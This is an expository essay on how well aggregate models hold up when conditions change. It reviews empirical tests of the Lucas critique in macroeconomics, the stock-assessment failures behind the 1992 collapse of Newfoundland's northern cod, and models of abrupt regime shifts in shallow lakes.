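Blinder tested this in 1988 by regressing US inflation on its own past values from 1955 to 1987. He found no statistically significant changes in the weights on past inflation and took this as direct evidence against the critique. But Lucas would also expect this result if policy had not changed the pattern of inflation much, since people would then have had no reason to revise how they forecast it.

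A clear change of policy provides a better test. In October 1979 the Federal Reserve, under its new chairman Paul Volcker, switched from targeting interest rates to targeting the money supply in order to bring down inflation. Olivier Blanchard (1984) took two equations from large models of the 1970s and re-estimated them, adding one year of data at a time, to see whether their coefficients moved after the change. The coefficients of the first, a Phillips curve for wages estimated in 1978, hardly changed, at least until 1982. The second equation, which related long-term to short-term interest rates, did shift. Blanchard concluded that the relation between interest rates was very much subject to the Lucas critique.

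The contrast would make sense if bond traders, whose profits depend on anticipating the Federal Reserve, revised their expectations quickly while employers and workers did not. That would agree with Malinvaud's view that people notice the policies that affect them directly. But Blanchard pointed out that his wage result could also mean that expectations played little part in setting wages.

Robert Gordon and Stephen King (1982) first tested whether policy had changed. They found a break in the Federal Reserve's rule for money growth in early 1967, but none in their equation for inflation between 1954 and 1980. They therefore used that equation to estimate how much output the country would lose for each percentage point reduction in inflation. Lucas's argument suggests that such estimates are too high, because people who expect lower inflation will adjust their wages and prices without a long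 recession. But later studies found that the loss during the Volcker disinflation was close to estimates from the late 1970s. Bennett McCallum objected that people might not have believed that the Federal Reserve would persist. If so, they had no reason to change their expectations quickly, and the large loss does not refute Lucas. It does show that a government could not have relied on an announcement to keep the loss small.

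Fuhrer later tested the American Phillips curve on a longer run of data. He modeled inflation using past inflation, unemployment and oil prices, and required the weights on past inflation to sum to one. The estimated effect of unemployment was the same for 1960 to 1979 as for 1960 to 1993. When he used the earlier estimates to simulate the 1980s, with no actual inflation figures after the start, the equation tracked the fall in inflation very well.

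Fuhrer's direct test for a break around 1980 gave a mixed result. In the equation for consumer prices excluding food and energy, the weights on past inflation appeared to shift in 1980 and return to their old values by 1983. Those dates nearly match the period in which the Federal Reserve used its new procedures, so a supporter of Lucas could attribute the shift to a temporary change in expectations. Fuhrer attributed it to three years of very erratic price data. The wage equation showed no shift, which supports his explanation. He concluded that, empirically, the critique did not apply to the Phillips curve.

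Other surveys also found little evidence for Lucas's critique. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in a large citation index that cited his essay and found virtually no empirical evidence for the critique. They also described several studies that tested whether a relation stayed constant while the process behind its explanatory variables changed. Many did, including one for the demand for money in the United Kingdom. This result also qualifies Goodhart's law, which came from the breakdown of relations of this kind, since some of them can evidently hold up if economists specify them well.

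### Larger changes of regime

The Volcker disinflation was the largest change in American monetary policy since the Second World War, but it was small compared with the end of the gold standard. Alogoskoufis and Smith (1989), in *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, tested whether the parameters of wage equations changed when the behaviour of price inflation did, using annual data from 1857 to 1987 for the United Kingdom and from 1892 to 1987 for the United States. They found sizeable and statistically significant shifts. The two main shifts coincided with the end of the classical gold standard in 1914 and the disintegration in the late 1960s of the Bretton Woods system, which had tied currencies to the dollar and the dollar to gold.

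In *The Phillips Curve, the Persistence of Inflation, and the Lucas Critique* (1991), Alogoskoufis and Smith found that inflation was significantly more persistent under managed exchange rates than under fixed rates based on gold, and that Phillips curves with expectations reflected the difference. Lucas's formula with ρ describes this kind of change. If inflation soon returns to normal, a high rate this year is a poor guide to next year's, so wage setters can largely ignore it, but they can't once inflation tends to last. A later comment with the same title identified an error in the theoretical model that Alogoskoufis and Smith used to explain the difference, but the correction doesn't affect the measured shifts.

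Dates alone cannot prove that monetary policy caused these shifts. The first coincided with the outbreak of a world war, which changed labour markets in many other ways. The second is hard to reconcile with the stable inflation equation that Gordon and King found for the same years, although they used a much shorter sample and studied prices instead of wages. Even so, the long series include changes of regime that the post-war American data do not, and the shifts appear where Lucas would have expected them.

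### Whether the recommended cure was more stable

Lucas's followers tried to build models from parameters that policy would not change, such as people's preferences, and to represent expectations explicitly. Showing that the old models are unstable does not show that these are more stable. *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?* (Estrella and Fuhrer, 1999) applied the same tests to both kinds of model.

Estrella and Fuhrer used three small models of the US economy from 1966 to 1997, each with equations for inflation, total demand and the Federal Reserve's interest rate. In the backward-looking model, inflation and demand depended on their own past. In a forward-looking model, they depended on rational expectations of the future, and other economists had derived the equations for them from the choices of optimising households and firms. The third model was also forward-looking, but its random shocks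 could persist. Estrella and Fuhrer tested whether the parameters for inflation and demand stayed the same when monetary policy changed. The table gives the probability of finding differences as large as those in the data if the parameters had been constant, so a low figure is evidence of instability.

| Model | One break in 1979 | Breaks in 1979, 1982 and 1987 | One break at an unknown date |
|---|---|---|---|
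| Backward-looking | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.019 |
| Forward-looking | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Forward-looking, persistent shocks | 0.0015 | 0.013 | below 0.001 |

The forward-looking models did worse in every test. The backward-looking model appeared stable when Estrella and Fuhrer specified the break dates in advance, but not when they let the data choose the date, and they concluded that none of the three models could be called stable over the whole period. The results for the forward-looking models also need some care, because the simple version fitted so badly that its predicted inflation moved in the opposite direction to actual inflation, and its instability came entirely from shifts in the intercepts. For the version with persistent shocks, a correction for the small sample raised one of the low p-values to 0.11.

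These findings count against the idea that including explicit expectations in a model guarantees a structural relation. The model can still be wrong about how people form expectations or what they are trying to achieve, in which case its supposedly deep parameters will also shift when policy changes. Nor will an equation necessarily fail because it leaves expectations out.

### What survives of the critique

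The logic of the Lucas critique still holds. Modigliani, Blinder and Fischer all granted that a policy can change the behaviour that economists used to estimate their equations, and none of the tests bears on whether this is possible.

Lucas's examples are a poor guide to the size of the effect. He obtained his tax-credit ratios of 4.5 and 7 by assuming that firms know exactly how the government will behave and adjust within a year. American wage setters in the early 1980s seem to have changed their behaviour much less than his theory suggested they might. Castelnuovo (2006), in *Regime Shifts and the Stability of Backward-Looking Phillips Curves in Open Economies*, illustrates how a valid critique can have modest consequences. He generated artificial data from a model of Sweden's move to a floating exchange rate in 1992 and fitted a backward-looking Phillips curve to the data. The policy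 change had a statistically relevant effect on the curve, but the effect's economic importance was not overwhelming.

The evidence best fits a Lucas effect whose size depends on how much the policy rule changes and how closely people watch it. The effect was large enough to see in bond markets after 1979, and probably in wages after the end of the gold standard. In *The History of the Phillips Curve* (2011), Gordon similarly treats the two main theoretical responses to the curve's troubles after 1975 as legitimate, each for a different environment.

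A policymaker can therefore use an old equation for a modest change with more confidence than Lucas allowed, provided that the equation has remained stable through similar changes. Estrella and Fuhrer warn that past stability offers no assurance about a shift that has not yet occurred. The critique is thus strongest for unprecedented policies, because there is no comparable past change on which to test the equation.

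## Fish stock models and the collapse of the northern cod, 1954 to 2026

Lucas's argument does not apply directly to fish, because they do not form expectations about government policy. But fishing crews respond to policy, and fish change where they gather as their numbers and surroundings change. Fisheries scientists summarise all this in a few figures, mainly a stock's biomass (the combined weight of its fish) and the share of it that boats catch each year.

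The best-known failure of such a summary involved the northern cod, a population of Atlantic cod off southern Labrador and eastern Newfoundland. Government scientists overestimated the stock in the 1980s, and in 1992 Canada closed the fishery, which was about five centuries old.

### The Schaefer model

In 1954 the biologist Milner Schaefer published a model that treats a whole stock as a single quantity. Let B be its biomass, C the yearly catch, and K the carrying capacity, which is the biomass the stock would settle at if nobody fished. The constant r is the yearly growth rate of a very small stock. Then

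change in B per year = rB(1 − B/K) − C.

A stock adds little weight when it is small, because few fish are breeding, and when it is close to K, because food and space run short. Growth is greatest at B = K/2, where it equals rK/4. This is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch that boats can take year after year without shrinking the stock. If r is 0.4 and K is 1 million tonnes, the maximum sustainable yield is 100,000 tonnes a year from a stock of 500,000 tonnes, a harvest rate of 20%.

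A government that fixes the quota at this maximum leaves itself no margin for error. With C equal to rK/4, the equation simplifies to

change in B per year = −(r/K)(K/2 − B)².

If the stock is really 400,000 tonnes, it loses only 4,000 tonnes in the first year, which no survey would detect. At 300,000 tonnes, it loses 16,000 tonnes a year. The stock takes nearly 17 years to fall from 400,000 tonnes to 200,000, and then disappears in just over three years.

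Taking a fixed share of the stock is safer. At a harvest rate of 20%, boats take 80,000 tonnes from a stock of 400,000. The stock grows by 96,000 tonnes, so it recovers. But the government needs an estimate of the biomass every year. If its scientists always estimate twice the true figure, a 20% target removes 40% of the stock. That equals r, the stock's maximum growth rate, so the stock declines towards zero.

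The right harvest rate also depends on r, which is hard to measure. *Five centuries of cod catches in Eastern Canada* (Schijns, Froese and colleagues, 2021) fitted a version of Schaefer's equation to northern cod catches since 1508, and assumed, based on earlier studies, that r was between 0.095 and 0.3. The harvest rate that gives the maximum yield is r/2, so this range implies a rate of about 5% to 15% a year.

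The model leaves out the ages of the fish, where they live and what they eat. All of these affect r and K, so the equation is a structural relation for changes in the catch only if these factors stay roughly constant, which they did not for northern cod. In *Extending the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Assessment Model*, Regular (2025) points out that natural deaths, growth, the age at which cod mature and the ages that boats catch have all changed since 1954. The biomass that gives the maximum yield differs by about a million tonnes depending on which years are averaged.

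### Reconstructing a stock from its catches

Canadian government scientists used a more detailed method, sequential population analysis, which keeps track of age. All the fish born in one year form a year class, and scientists can work out its past size by starting from the survivors and adding back the fish that have died. Suppose that natural causes kill fish at a constant rate M and that boats take their catch around the middle of the year. Then

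fish alive at the start of a year = (survivors at the end × e^M) + (catch × e^(M/2)).

But nobody knows how many survivors there are. The table shows an invented year class traced back from age 7, using two guesses at that number. M is 0.2, which means about 18% of the fish would die each year without fishing.

| Age | Caught at that age | Alive, if 100,000 reach age 7 | Alive, if 200,000 reach age 7 | Excess from the higher guess |
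|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | not yet known | 100,000 | 200,000 | 100% |
| 6 | 50,000 | 177,000 | 300,000 | 69% |
| 5 | 80,000 | 305,000 | 454,000 | 49% |
| 4 | 100,000 | 483,000 | 665,000 | 38% |

The excess is smaller for earlier years because recorded catches make up more of the total. The method is therefore least reliable for the present stock, which a government needs to know when it sets a quota. Scientists have to calibrate the analysis by choosing the number of survivors that makes the reconstructed stock rise and fall in step with another index of fish numbers.

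### Hyperstability

One such index is catch per unit effort, the fish caught per hour or other unit of fishing. It costs little to collect because commercial boats are fishing anyway. The usual assumption is that

catch rate = qB,

where q, the catchability, is the share of the stock that one unit of effort takes. If q is constant, the catch rate halves when the stock halves. A more general formula is

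catch rate = aB^b.

When b equals one, the catch rate is proportional to the stock, as before. When b is less than one, the catch rate falls more slowly than the stock, a pattern fisheries scientists call hyperstability. If b is 0.5 and the catch rate is at 70% of its old level, the stock is at 0.7², or 49%, of its old size.

| Fall in catch rate | Fall in stock if b = 1 | Fall in stock if b = 0.5 |
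|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 19% |
| 30% | 30% | 51% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |

Hyperstability arises because captains fish where they expect dense groups of fish. Their catch rate therefore mostly reflects how dense those groups are. If the remaining fish keep gathering as tightly as before, a trawler can fill its net almost as fast from a small stock as from a large one.

Better boats and equipment cause a separate error. If they raise q by 5% a year, the catch rate will be about 40% higher after seven years even if the stock hasn't grown. Neither error requires anyone to make the catch rate an official target, as in Goodhart's law, because crews already have good reason to keep it high.

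### The northern cod, 1977 to 1992

In the century before 1950, boats caught an average of about 250,000 tonnes of northern cod a year without any obvious sign of decline. Large foreign trawlers then began to fish the deep water where cod gather to spawn, and the catch reached about 800,000 tonnes in 1968. The stock collapsed for the first time in the 1970s. In 1977 Canada took control of the waters within 200 nautical miles of its coast, greatly reduced foreign fishing, and set out to rebuild the stock. By 1984 it aimed to catch about 20% of the exploitable biomass each year.

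Two fisheries caught northern cod. Offshore trawlers mainly fished the spawning concentrations in winter. Inshore crews used traps, gillnets and lines, and relied on the cod coming close to land in summer. The assessments used the trawlers' catch rates and research vessel surveys, but had no index of inshore catch rates.

Baird, Bishop and Murphy, three of the department's scientists, later explained how the estimates went wrong in *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels*. From 1980 to 1987, they and their colleagues calibrated the analysis with combinations of the two indices. The surveys always implied a smaller stock than the catch rates did. The scientists had no justification for giving either index more weight, and they usually settled on a figure midway between the two estimates.

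In the 1987 assessment, the surveys and the catch rates seemed to be coming into agreement, because the 1986 survey had found far more cod than earlier ones. The stock could not have grown that fast, but the scientists had reason to think the 1984 and 1985 surveys had been too low. The water in those years was the coldest since the surveys began, and the surveys had also found fewer of some flatfish that boats hardly fished. The scientists estimated the biomass of cod aged four and over at about 1.5 million tonnes.

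Their suspicion about 1984 and 1985 was correct, but the 1986 survey estimate was much too high. By 1990 the department's estimate of the 1986 biomass was about 60% of the 1987 figure. The catch-rate index, which more than tripled between 1978 and 1985, was also misleading. Baird and colleagues attribute part of the increase to a more efficient fleet.

The department realised in autumn 1988 that it had overestimated the stock, and confirmed this early in 1989 with another year of data and a more objective calibration method. Its usual harvest rule now implied a catch of 125,000 tonnes for 1989, less than half the previous quota, but the government set the quota at 235,000 tonnes. The scientists expected that catch to keep the biomass about level over the year, so at best it would have stopped the decline without rebuilding the stock.

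Inshore fishers had been openly and increasingly sceptical of the official account. In *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock*, Harris (1990) told the fisheries minister that officials might have taken this as a warning if they had been less committed to believing their strategy was working. Inshore crews could not follow the fish offshore, so they would have noticed a shortage that the trawlers' catch rates concealed. But inshore catches could also mislead, since changes in the water could keep cod away from the coast for years at a time.

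Harris found that fishing mortality, the rate at which fishing kills fish, had been at least double the intended level since 1977. The stock still grew until 1984 because unusually many young fish joined it. By the time of the report, the rate was at least 0.45, which removes about a third of the fish each year. Harris recommended cutting it immediately to 0.30 and then to 0.20. He also warned against confusing "convenient mathematical abstractions" such as constant catchability with living fish, but he saw no immediate threat to the stock's survival.

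In 1992 the Canadian government declared a moratorium on fishing northern cod, and about 30,000 people lost their jobs almost immediately. *In cod we trust* (Forward, 2026) describes this as the largest layoff in Canadian history.

### How much the catch rates mattered

In 1999 the fisheries scientists George Rose and David Kulka argued that the remaining northern cod had gathered more densely as the stock declined, so that trawlers' catch rates rose.

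This can happen because the catch rate depends on the density of fish where the boats are working, not directly on the size of the whole stock. Suppose the catch rate varies with this local density to the power 0.5. If the stock halves but covers the same area, the catch rate falls by 29%. If the stock halves while its area shrinks to a quarter, the density doubles and the catch rate rises by 41%. No single exponent relating catch rate to total biomass could describe both cases. As in the two-group economy, the outcome depends on how the total is distributed as well as on its size.

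Shelton (2005), in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, questioned how much this had affected the official assessments. He tried different mathematical relations between catch rate and stock size, and re-estimated past stock sizes from research surveys alone. He agreed that calibrating with commercial catch rates had contributed to overestimates in some years, but found no evidence that the assumed relation between catch rate and stock size had been a significant factor in the collapse.

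The two findings are compatible. Trawlers' catch rates can be a poor guide to a stock even if they did not determine the official estimate, which also drew on surveys. The department had already cut its estimate before the government set the quota for 1989, and by 1990 it had dropped the earliest catch-rate data from its calibration. Hyperstability could have misled anyone who judged the stock only by trawlers' catch rates, but it is a poor explanation of the 1989 quota.

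Much of the overestimate in the 1980s came from bad or scarce data. The indices covered only a few years, so a single unusual survey could change the result. Harris also mentions misreported catches and fish that crews threw back without recording. Micro-level behaviour also changed, as the fleet grew more efficient, the cod tended to gather and the trawlers were able to find them.

The quota for 1989 was a policy choice. The government knew that its own rule called for 125,000 tonnes but allowed nearly twice as much. Schijns and colleagues note that it had also subsidised the building of a national fishing fleet after 1977, which made lower quotas more painful. A better model of the stock would not have removed the pressure to keep quotas high.

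The cod's environment also changed. The year classes of 1983 and 1984 were among the weakest in 28 years of estimates. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's latest reconstruction, *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026), estimates that natural mortality among cod aged five and over rose from below 0.4 to a peak of 2.5 around 1992 to 1994. At that peak rate, about 92% of the fish would die within a year even without fishing. The water was extremely cold, and capelin, a small fish that cod eat, collapsed in 1991.

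A model with a constant natural mortality rate (M) could not have predicted such a change. The peak is uncertain because a model can count unrecorded catches as natural deaths, although the current one is designed to correct for incomplete reporting. In the same reconstruction, fishing killed more of these older cod than natural causes did for most of the period from the 1950s to the 1980s. Heavy fishing had probably left the stock with little protection against a few very bad years.

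### A slow recovery and a new threshold

The department first expected the moratorium to last two years. It lasted 32, although small inshore fisheries continued in most of those years. Spawning biomass, the weight of the mature fish, reached its lowest point in 1995 and remained low for the rest of the decade. It grew considerably between 2010 and 2016, then stayed roughly level until 2024.

Regular, who works for the department, thinks that a shortage of food, especially capelin, has been the biggest obstacle. Schijns and colleagues included a different explanation in their model, that fish may breed less successfully when there are few of them. When a stock falls below a quarter of K, they multiply its growth by 4B/K. In the example with r at 0.4 and K at 1 million tonnes, a stock of 100,000 tonnes would add 14,400 tonnes a year instead of 36,000. Regular reports no evidence of this effect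 in northern cod, even at the lowest stock sizes on record, but thinks it might appear at still lower ones. Another possibility is that the whole ecosystem had moved into a different stable state, as some lakes do.

The crisis officially ended partly because Canada's fisheries department changed its definition of a "critical" stock. A stock is critical if its spawning biomass is below a limit reference point. From 2010, the limit for northern cod was its average spawning biomass in the 1980s. The department replaced this with 40% of the biomass that would give the maximum sustainable yield. Under the new limit and a revised model, the stock was no longer critical. The commercial fishery reopened in 2024.

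Regular had recommended keeping a limit based on recruitment, the number of young fish that join the stock. That limit varied by 48,000 tonnes across models with different assumptions about natural mortality, while the limit based on maximum yield varied by about 260,000 tonnes. The department's 2026 figures imply a limit of roughly 240,000 tonnes, so the choice of model could change the limit by more than its full value.

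In the 2026 assessment, the department estimates the spawning biomass at 542,000 tonnes, with a 95% confidence interval of 423,000 to 696,000. This is 2.3 times the limit, and the department puts the probability that the stock is in the "healthy" zone at 70%. The previous year's report, Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025), had not defined a boundary for that zone.

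The campaign group Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* (2026) argues that the new status doesn't reflect a meaningful increase in the amount of cod. That goes too far if the department's estimates are roughly right, because they show spawning biomass rising by 60% between 2024 and 2026. But the department acknowledges that successive assessments have lowered the thresholds, so that the stock's status has tended to improve more than the change in biomass justifies.

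The department also faced conflicting data, as its predecessors had in the 1980s. Scientists tag cod and estimate fishing mortality from the tags that fishers return. Catches have risen since the reopening but tag returns have not, so the tags imply less fishing than the catches and surveys do. Fishers may have become less likely to return tags, or the surveys may be missing fish in places they don't cover. The department temporarily excluded all tagging data from 2020 onwards. After that, the model's past estimates no longer shifted each time new data were added, but this doesn't establish which data were wrong. Excluding the tags probably made the stock estimate lower, and so more cautious, because the lower fishing rate they implied would mean a larger stock for the same catch.

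The quota rose from 18,000 tonnes in 2024 to 38,000 in 2025 and 59,000 in 2026, according to SeafoodSource's *Canada increases Northern cod quota by 55 percent*. The conservation group Oceans North (2026) had asked the government to hold total removals at the 2025 level of 42,867 tonnes, partly because nobody fully monitors the recreational catch. The department projects that if removals were one and a half times the 2025 level, close to what the new quota implies, the stock would have a 44% chance of being smaller in 2029 than in 2026 and a 5% chance of being critical again. At the 2025 level, the chances would be 36% and 3%.

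Estimates of the share of the stock that boats are taking differ. The fishers' union president gave a harvest rate of 12% in VOCM's *DFO says Northern Cod in ‘Healthy Zone’* (2026), while a university scientist told Forward that it was 5% to 7%. The lower range fits the reported catch for 2025 as a share of that year's spawning biomass, and the higher figure fits the removals expected under the new quota. By either estimate, the government's target is now well below the 20% of the 1980s. If the true stock were half the estimate, boats would be taking at most about a quarter of it, considerably less than the share they took in the 1980s as a result of an error of that size.

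### Looking back at 230 fish stocks

The overestimate of northern cod was large, but errors in this direction are common. In *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries*, Edgar, Bates and colleagues compared 986 assessments of 230 stocks worldwide, including most of the largest fisheries. From each older assessment, they took the estimate of spawning biomass for its final year, which was the current figure when managers used it. They then found the most recent assessment's estimate for the same year. To make stocks comparable, they divided each biomass by the highest in that stock's history.

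Judged by the newest assessments, the older ones were too high for 152 of the 230 stocks (66%) and too low for 77. The average overestimate across all the stocks was 11.5%, but in 17% of cases the older figure was more than one and a half times the newer one, and in 8.5% it was more than double. The 1987 estimate for northern cod, at about 1.7 times the later figure, would be among the worse cases but not extraordinary.

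The errors were largest for collapsed stocks, where they could do the most harm. Edgar and colleagues define these as stocks below 10% of their historical maximum, and estimates made 14 years earlier were about twice the newest figures. For stocks near their maximum, the older estimates were about a fifth too low. Overestimates also tended to be larger where the sea was warming quickly, as one would expect if conditions were outside the range used to fit the models.

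Edgar and colleagues also found "phantom recoveries" in overfished stocks. Older assessments often showed biomass rising in the last two years of the record, but later assessments of the same years showed no rise. The backward calculation can produce this pattern. If scientists overestimate the number of survivors, the error is greatest in the final year and smaller in earlier years, so a stable stock appears to be growing. A manager might then raise the quota for a stock that had not recovered.

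All these results depend on the assumption that the newest assessment is the best available guide to the truth. Edgar and colleagues justify this by noting that it uses the longest data series and the most knowledge about how to build the model. The argument is fairly strong for estimates of a year long past, because boats have since caught many of the fish alive then, and those catches are on record.

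The newest figure may still be biased, because every assessment of a stock may share the same mistake, such as assuming constant natural mortality when the true rate has risen. The next assessment will also revise the one that now serves as the standard, so estimates treated as true this year will later be counted as errors. Measuring bias properly requires a known true value, which researchers have in a simulation, where they specify the fish population, but not for a real stock.

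The way Edgar and colleagues classified stocks could also exaggerate the contrast between overfished and healthy ones. They called a stock overfished if its newest estimate was below 40% of its historical maximum. Some stocks will fall below that line only because the newest estimate is too low, and their older estimates will then look too high by comparison. The opposite happens above the line. Edgar and colleagues got similar results when they classified stocks by their condition five years earlier. That is reassuring, but it probably doesn't remove the problem entirely, because an assessment that is too low for one year is often too low for the years around it. The problem doesn't affect the 11.5% average, which covers all the stocks.

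Fisheries scientists disagreed about the study's implications. In a news report reposted by Saving Seafood (2024), Ray Hilborn of the University of Washington said that many of the recommended practices were already in place and that many managers already compared new assessments with old ones. In *Taking stock of global fisheries*, a commentary published alongside the study, Froese and Pauly (2024) saw evidence of a deeper fault. They thought standard models overestimate how productive a depleted stock is, and so predict recoveries that don't happen.

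Froese and Pauly also doubt that adding detail to the models has helped. Some assessments have more than 40 parameters and settings, and scientists often have to choose several of the values without good evidence. They cite a comparison across nearly 100 stocks in which Schaefer's two-parameter equation described the relation between catches and biomass better than a widely used complex model did. The comparison tested fit to past records, so it does not show which model would better predict the effect of a new quota.

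Their more practical advice is to rely less on the estimate. They would set catches from the lower end of its confidence interval instead of the middle, let fish grow and reproduce before boats catch them, and close some areas to fishing. The last two measures can protect a stock even when nobody knows how large it is.

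## Lakes and other ecosystems that changed state abruptly, 1973 to 2026

After decades of little apparent harm from pollution or fishing, a clear lake can turn green within a few years, and seaweed can cover a coral reef. Ecologists call such an abrupt, lasting change a regime shift. Regime shifts are a hard test for aggregate models because the preceding years may show only gradual change. The damage can also persist after people remove its cause, which is one proposed explanation for the northern cod's slow recovery.

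### Two stable states under the same conditions

In Schaefer's model, a fish stock settles at one level for each harvest rate, and it grows back whenever boats take a smaller share. The Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling doubted that real ecosystems recover so reliably. In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973), he proposed that many of them have several "domains of attraction", each a set of starting points from which the ecosystem settles into the same state. An ecosystem recovers from a disturbance that leaves it inside its domain, but if the disturbance pushes it across the boundary, it moves to a different state and stays there after the disturbance ends.

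Holling used "stability" for how quickly a system returns to its usual state, and "resilience" for how much disturbance it can absorb before it changes. A system can have a lot of one and little of the other. He thought that trying to take the maximum sustained yield from a fish population could conceivably make extinction more likely.

Holling's evidence came largely from lakes. Boats on Lake Michigan caught about six million pounds of lake trout a year from 1898 to 1940. Catches then rose for four years, and by the 1950s the trout were nearly extinct. The likely trigger was the sea lamprey, a parasitic fish that had spread through the Great Lakes after a canal was built. There were still very few lampreys, but Holling argued that heavy fishing had already left the trout unable to withstand another cause of death. In the English lake Windermere, trapping greatly reduced the perch between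 1939 and 1942. Nobody had removed perch from the lake's northern basin since 1947, yet they had not returned to their old numbers. Holling admitted that his sample was biased and that some badly disturbed ecosystems had recovered fully.

The theoretical ecologist Robert May took up the idea in *Thresholds and breakpoints in ecosystems with a multiplicity of stable states* (1977). Beisner and colleagues (2003) point out that ecologists have since used "alternative stable states" in two senses. Some hold the environment fixed and ask how many communities could persist in it. Others, following May, ask what happens to an ecosystem as its environment changes, which is what a manager needs to know when deciding how much pollution to allow.

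For years, alternative ecosystem states seemed easier to find in models than in the real world, and critics strongly attacked the first experimental examples, according to *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001). Shallow lakes became the standard example.

### How a shallow lake can be clear or turbid

Most shallow lakes probably began with clear water and plenty of underwater plants. Sewage and farm runoff add phosphorus and other nutrients, which feed microscopic algae. For a long time the water may stay almost as clear as before. Then, within a short time, the algae multiply, the water becomes cloudy and the plants largely disappear.

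Each state maintains itself. Plants take up nutrients, hold the sediment in place, and shelter the water fleas that eat algae. Once the plants are gone, fish eat the exposed water fleas and stir up the mud as they search for food, so too little light reaches the bottom for plants to grow back.

Scheffer and colleagues derive two stable states from three assumptions: nutrients make water more turbid, plants make it less turbid, and plants disappear above some critical turbidity. Suppose turbidity equals the nutrient level N in a lake without plants and N/2 in a lake with plants, and that plants cannot live where turbidity exceeds 1. As nutrients increase, a lake with plants keeps them until N reaches 2, but once the plants are gone, they do not return until N falls to 1. Between those levels, the lake can be in either state, depending on its history.

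Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands followed roughly this pattern. *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes* (Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues, 2007) reports that the lake's plants disappeared in the late 1960s, when the water contained more than 0.20 milligrams of phosphorus per litre. They returned only when the concentration fell below 0.10, in the 1990s, after a long effort to reduce the phosphorus entering the lake. This is an example of hysteresis, in which the condition that triggered a change must be reversed well beyond the trigger point before the system returns to its earlier state.

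### A one-variable model of the jump

Scheffer and colleagues also give a minimal mathematical model. Let x be the phosphorus in the water. Then

dx/dt = a − bx + r x^p/(x^p + h^p).

Here a is the rate at which phosphorus flows in from outside, and b is the fraction of its phosphorus that the lake loses per unit of time. The last term is recycling, the phosphorus that returns to the water from within the lake. In many lakes, for example, decaying algae use up the oxygen near the bottom, and the sediment then releases more phosphorus. Recycling cannot exceed r, and it reaches half of r when x equals h. The exponent p sets how steeply recycling rises as x passes h.

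Let b, r and h all equal 1 and p equal 8. The lake is in balance when dx/dt is zero, which requires

a = x − x^8/(1 + x^8).

As x increases from zero, the right-hand side rises to 0.660 at x = 0.77, falls to 0.389 at x = 1.20, and then rises again. Three values of x therefore satisfy the equation for any inflow between 0.389 and 0.660. The lowest and highest are stable, and the middle one is unstable and separates their domains of attraction.

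| Inflow (a) | Phosphorus as inflow slowly rises in a clear lake | Phosphorus as inflow slowly falls in a turbid lake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.27 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.45 |
| 0.60 | 0.62 | 1.57 |
| 0.65 | 0.71 | 1.63 |
| 0.70 | 1.68 | 1.68 |

When the inflow passes 0.660, the clear state disappears and phosphorus climbs from 0.77 to 1.64. The clear water returns only after the inflow falls below 0.389, about 41% less than the level that caused the jump. Phosphorus then drops from 1.20 to 0.39.

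Suppose an analyst has data only from the years when the inflow rose from 0.2 to 0.5. Over those years, phosphorus rose from 0.20 to 0.50 in an almost straight line. Extending that line to an inflow of 0.7 gives a phosphorus level of 0.71, less than half the true figure of 1.68. The line also implies that any increase is easy to undo.

The analyst went wrong by assuming a straight line, not by aggregating. The model that gets the answer right is just as aggregated, since it describes the whole lake with one number and includes no plants, fish or water fleas. It still gives the point at which the lake flips, the size of the jump and the lower point at which it flips back. Dividing the lake into parts would not have helped if each part had its own straight line.

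Choosing the right curve is difficult because, at an inflow of 0.5, recycling adds only 0.004 to the phosphorus level of the clear lake. No realistic set of measurements from those years could show whether recycling would rise sharply at a phosphorus level of 1, at a level of 2 or not at all. In Haavelmo's terms, recycling has a large potential influence but almost no factual influence in the data. The exponent p also matters, because if it is 2 and the other values stay the same, the lake has only one stable state at every inflow and never jumps.

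Ecologists therefore need evidence about recycling beyond data from the years when the lake was stable. Scheffer and Carpenter (2003) conclude that field observations can hint at alternative stable states, but that a good diagnosis also requires experiments and models. In the book chapter *Understanding, Predicting, and Managing Regime Shifts in Lakes*, the lake ecologist Stephen Carpenter warns that statistical models fitted to past data tend to underestimate the chance of a shift, and that managers should not use them to conclude that the risk is negligible. Evidence from other lakes is of limited help because the critical inflow differs from lake to lake, as *Critical phosphorus loading of different types of shallow lakes* found using PCLake, a much more detailed model with several kinds of organism.

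### Shocks and shrinking resilience

A sudden shock can also turn a clear lake turbid before its inflow reaches the critical level. In the one-variable model, a clear lake with an inflow of 0.5 has a phosphorus level of 0.50, and the unstable balance point is at 1.00, so a storm that adds 0.2 has no lasting effect. At an inflow of 0.65, the clear lake is at 0.71 and the unstable balance point is at 0.82, so the same storm makes the lake turbid permanently. Between those two inflows, the phosphorus level rises by about 40%, while the largest shock the lake can absorb shrinks by almost 80%.

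When a lake changes abruptly, people can blame the wrong event. Scheffer and colleagues describe Lake Apopka in Florida, where gradual changes in the surrounding farmland had made the lake more vulnerable. A hurricane wiped out its plants in 1947 and probably triggered the collapse in water quality. They recommend that managers concentrate on slow changes such as nutrient build-up, which they can measure and control, instead of trying to prevent every disturbance.

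A shock can also turn a turbid lake clear. A turbid lake with an inflow of 0.5 has a phosphorus level of 1.45, and anything that pushes the level below 1.00 will restore clear water even if the inflow stays the same. Lake managers have tried to do this by removing most of the fish that eat water fleas. Scheffer and colleagues report that whole-lake experiments of this kind can restore clear water permanently if the nutrient level is not too high.

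### When one variable is too few

A model of the spruce budworm, a caterpillar that eats fir and spruce needles, needs more variables. Holling counted six outbreaks in eastern Canada since the early 1700s. The insect was extremely rare between outbreaks, but during them it killed most of the mature balsam fir.

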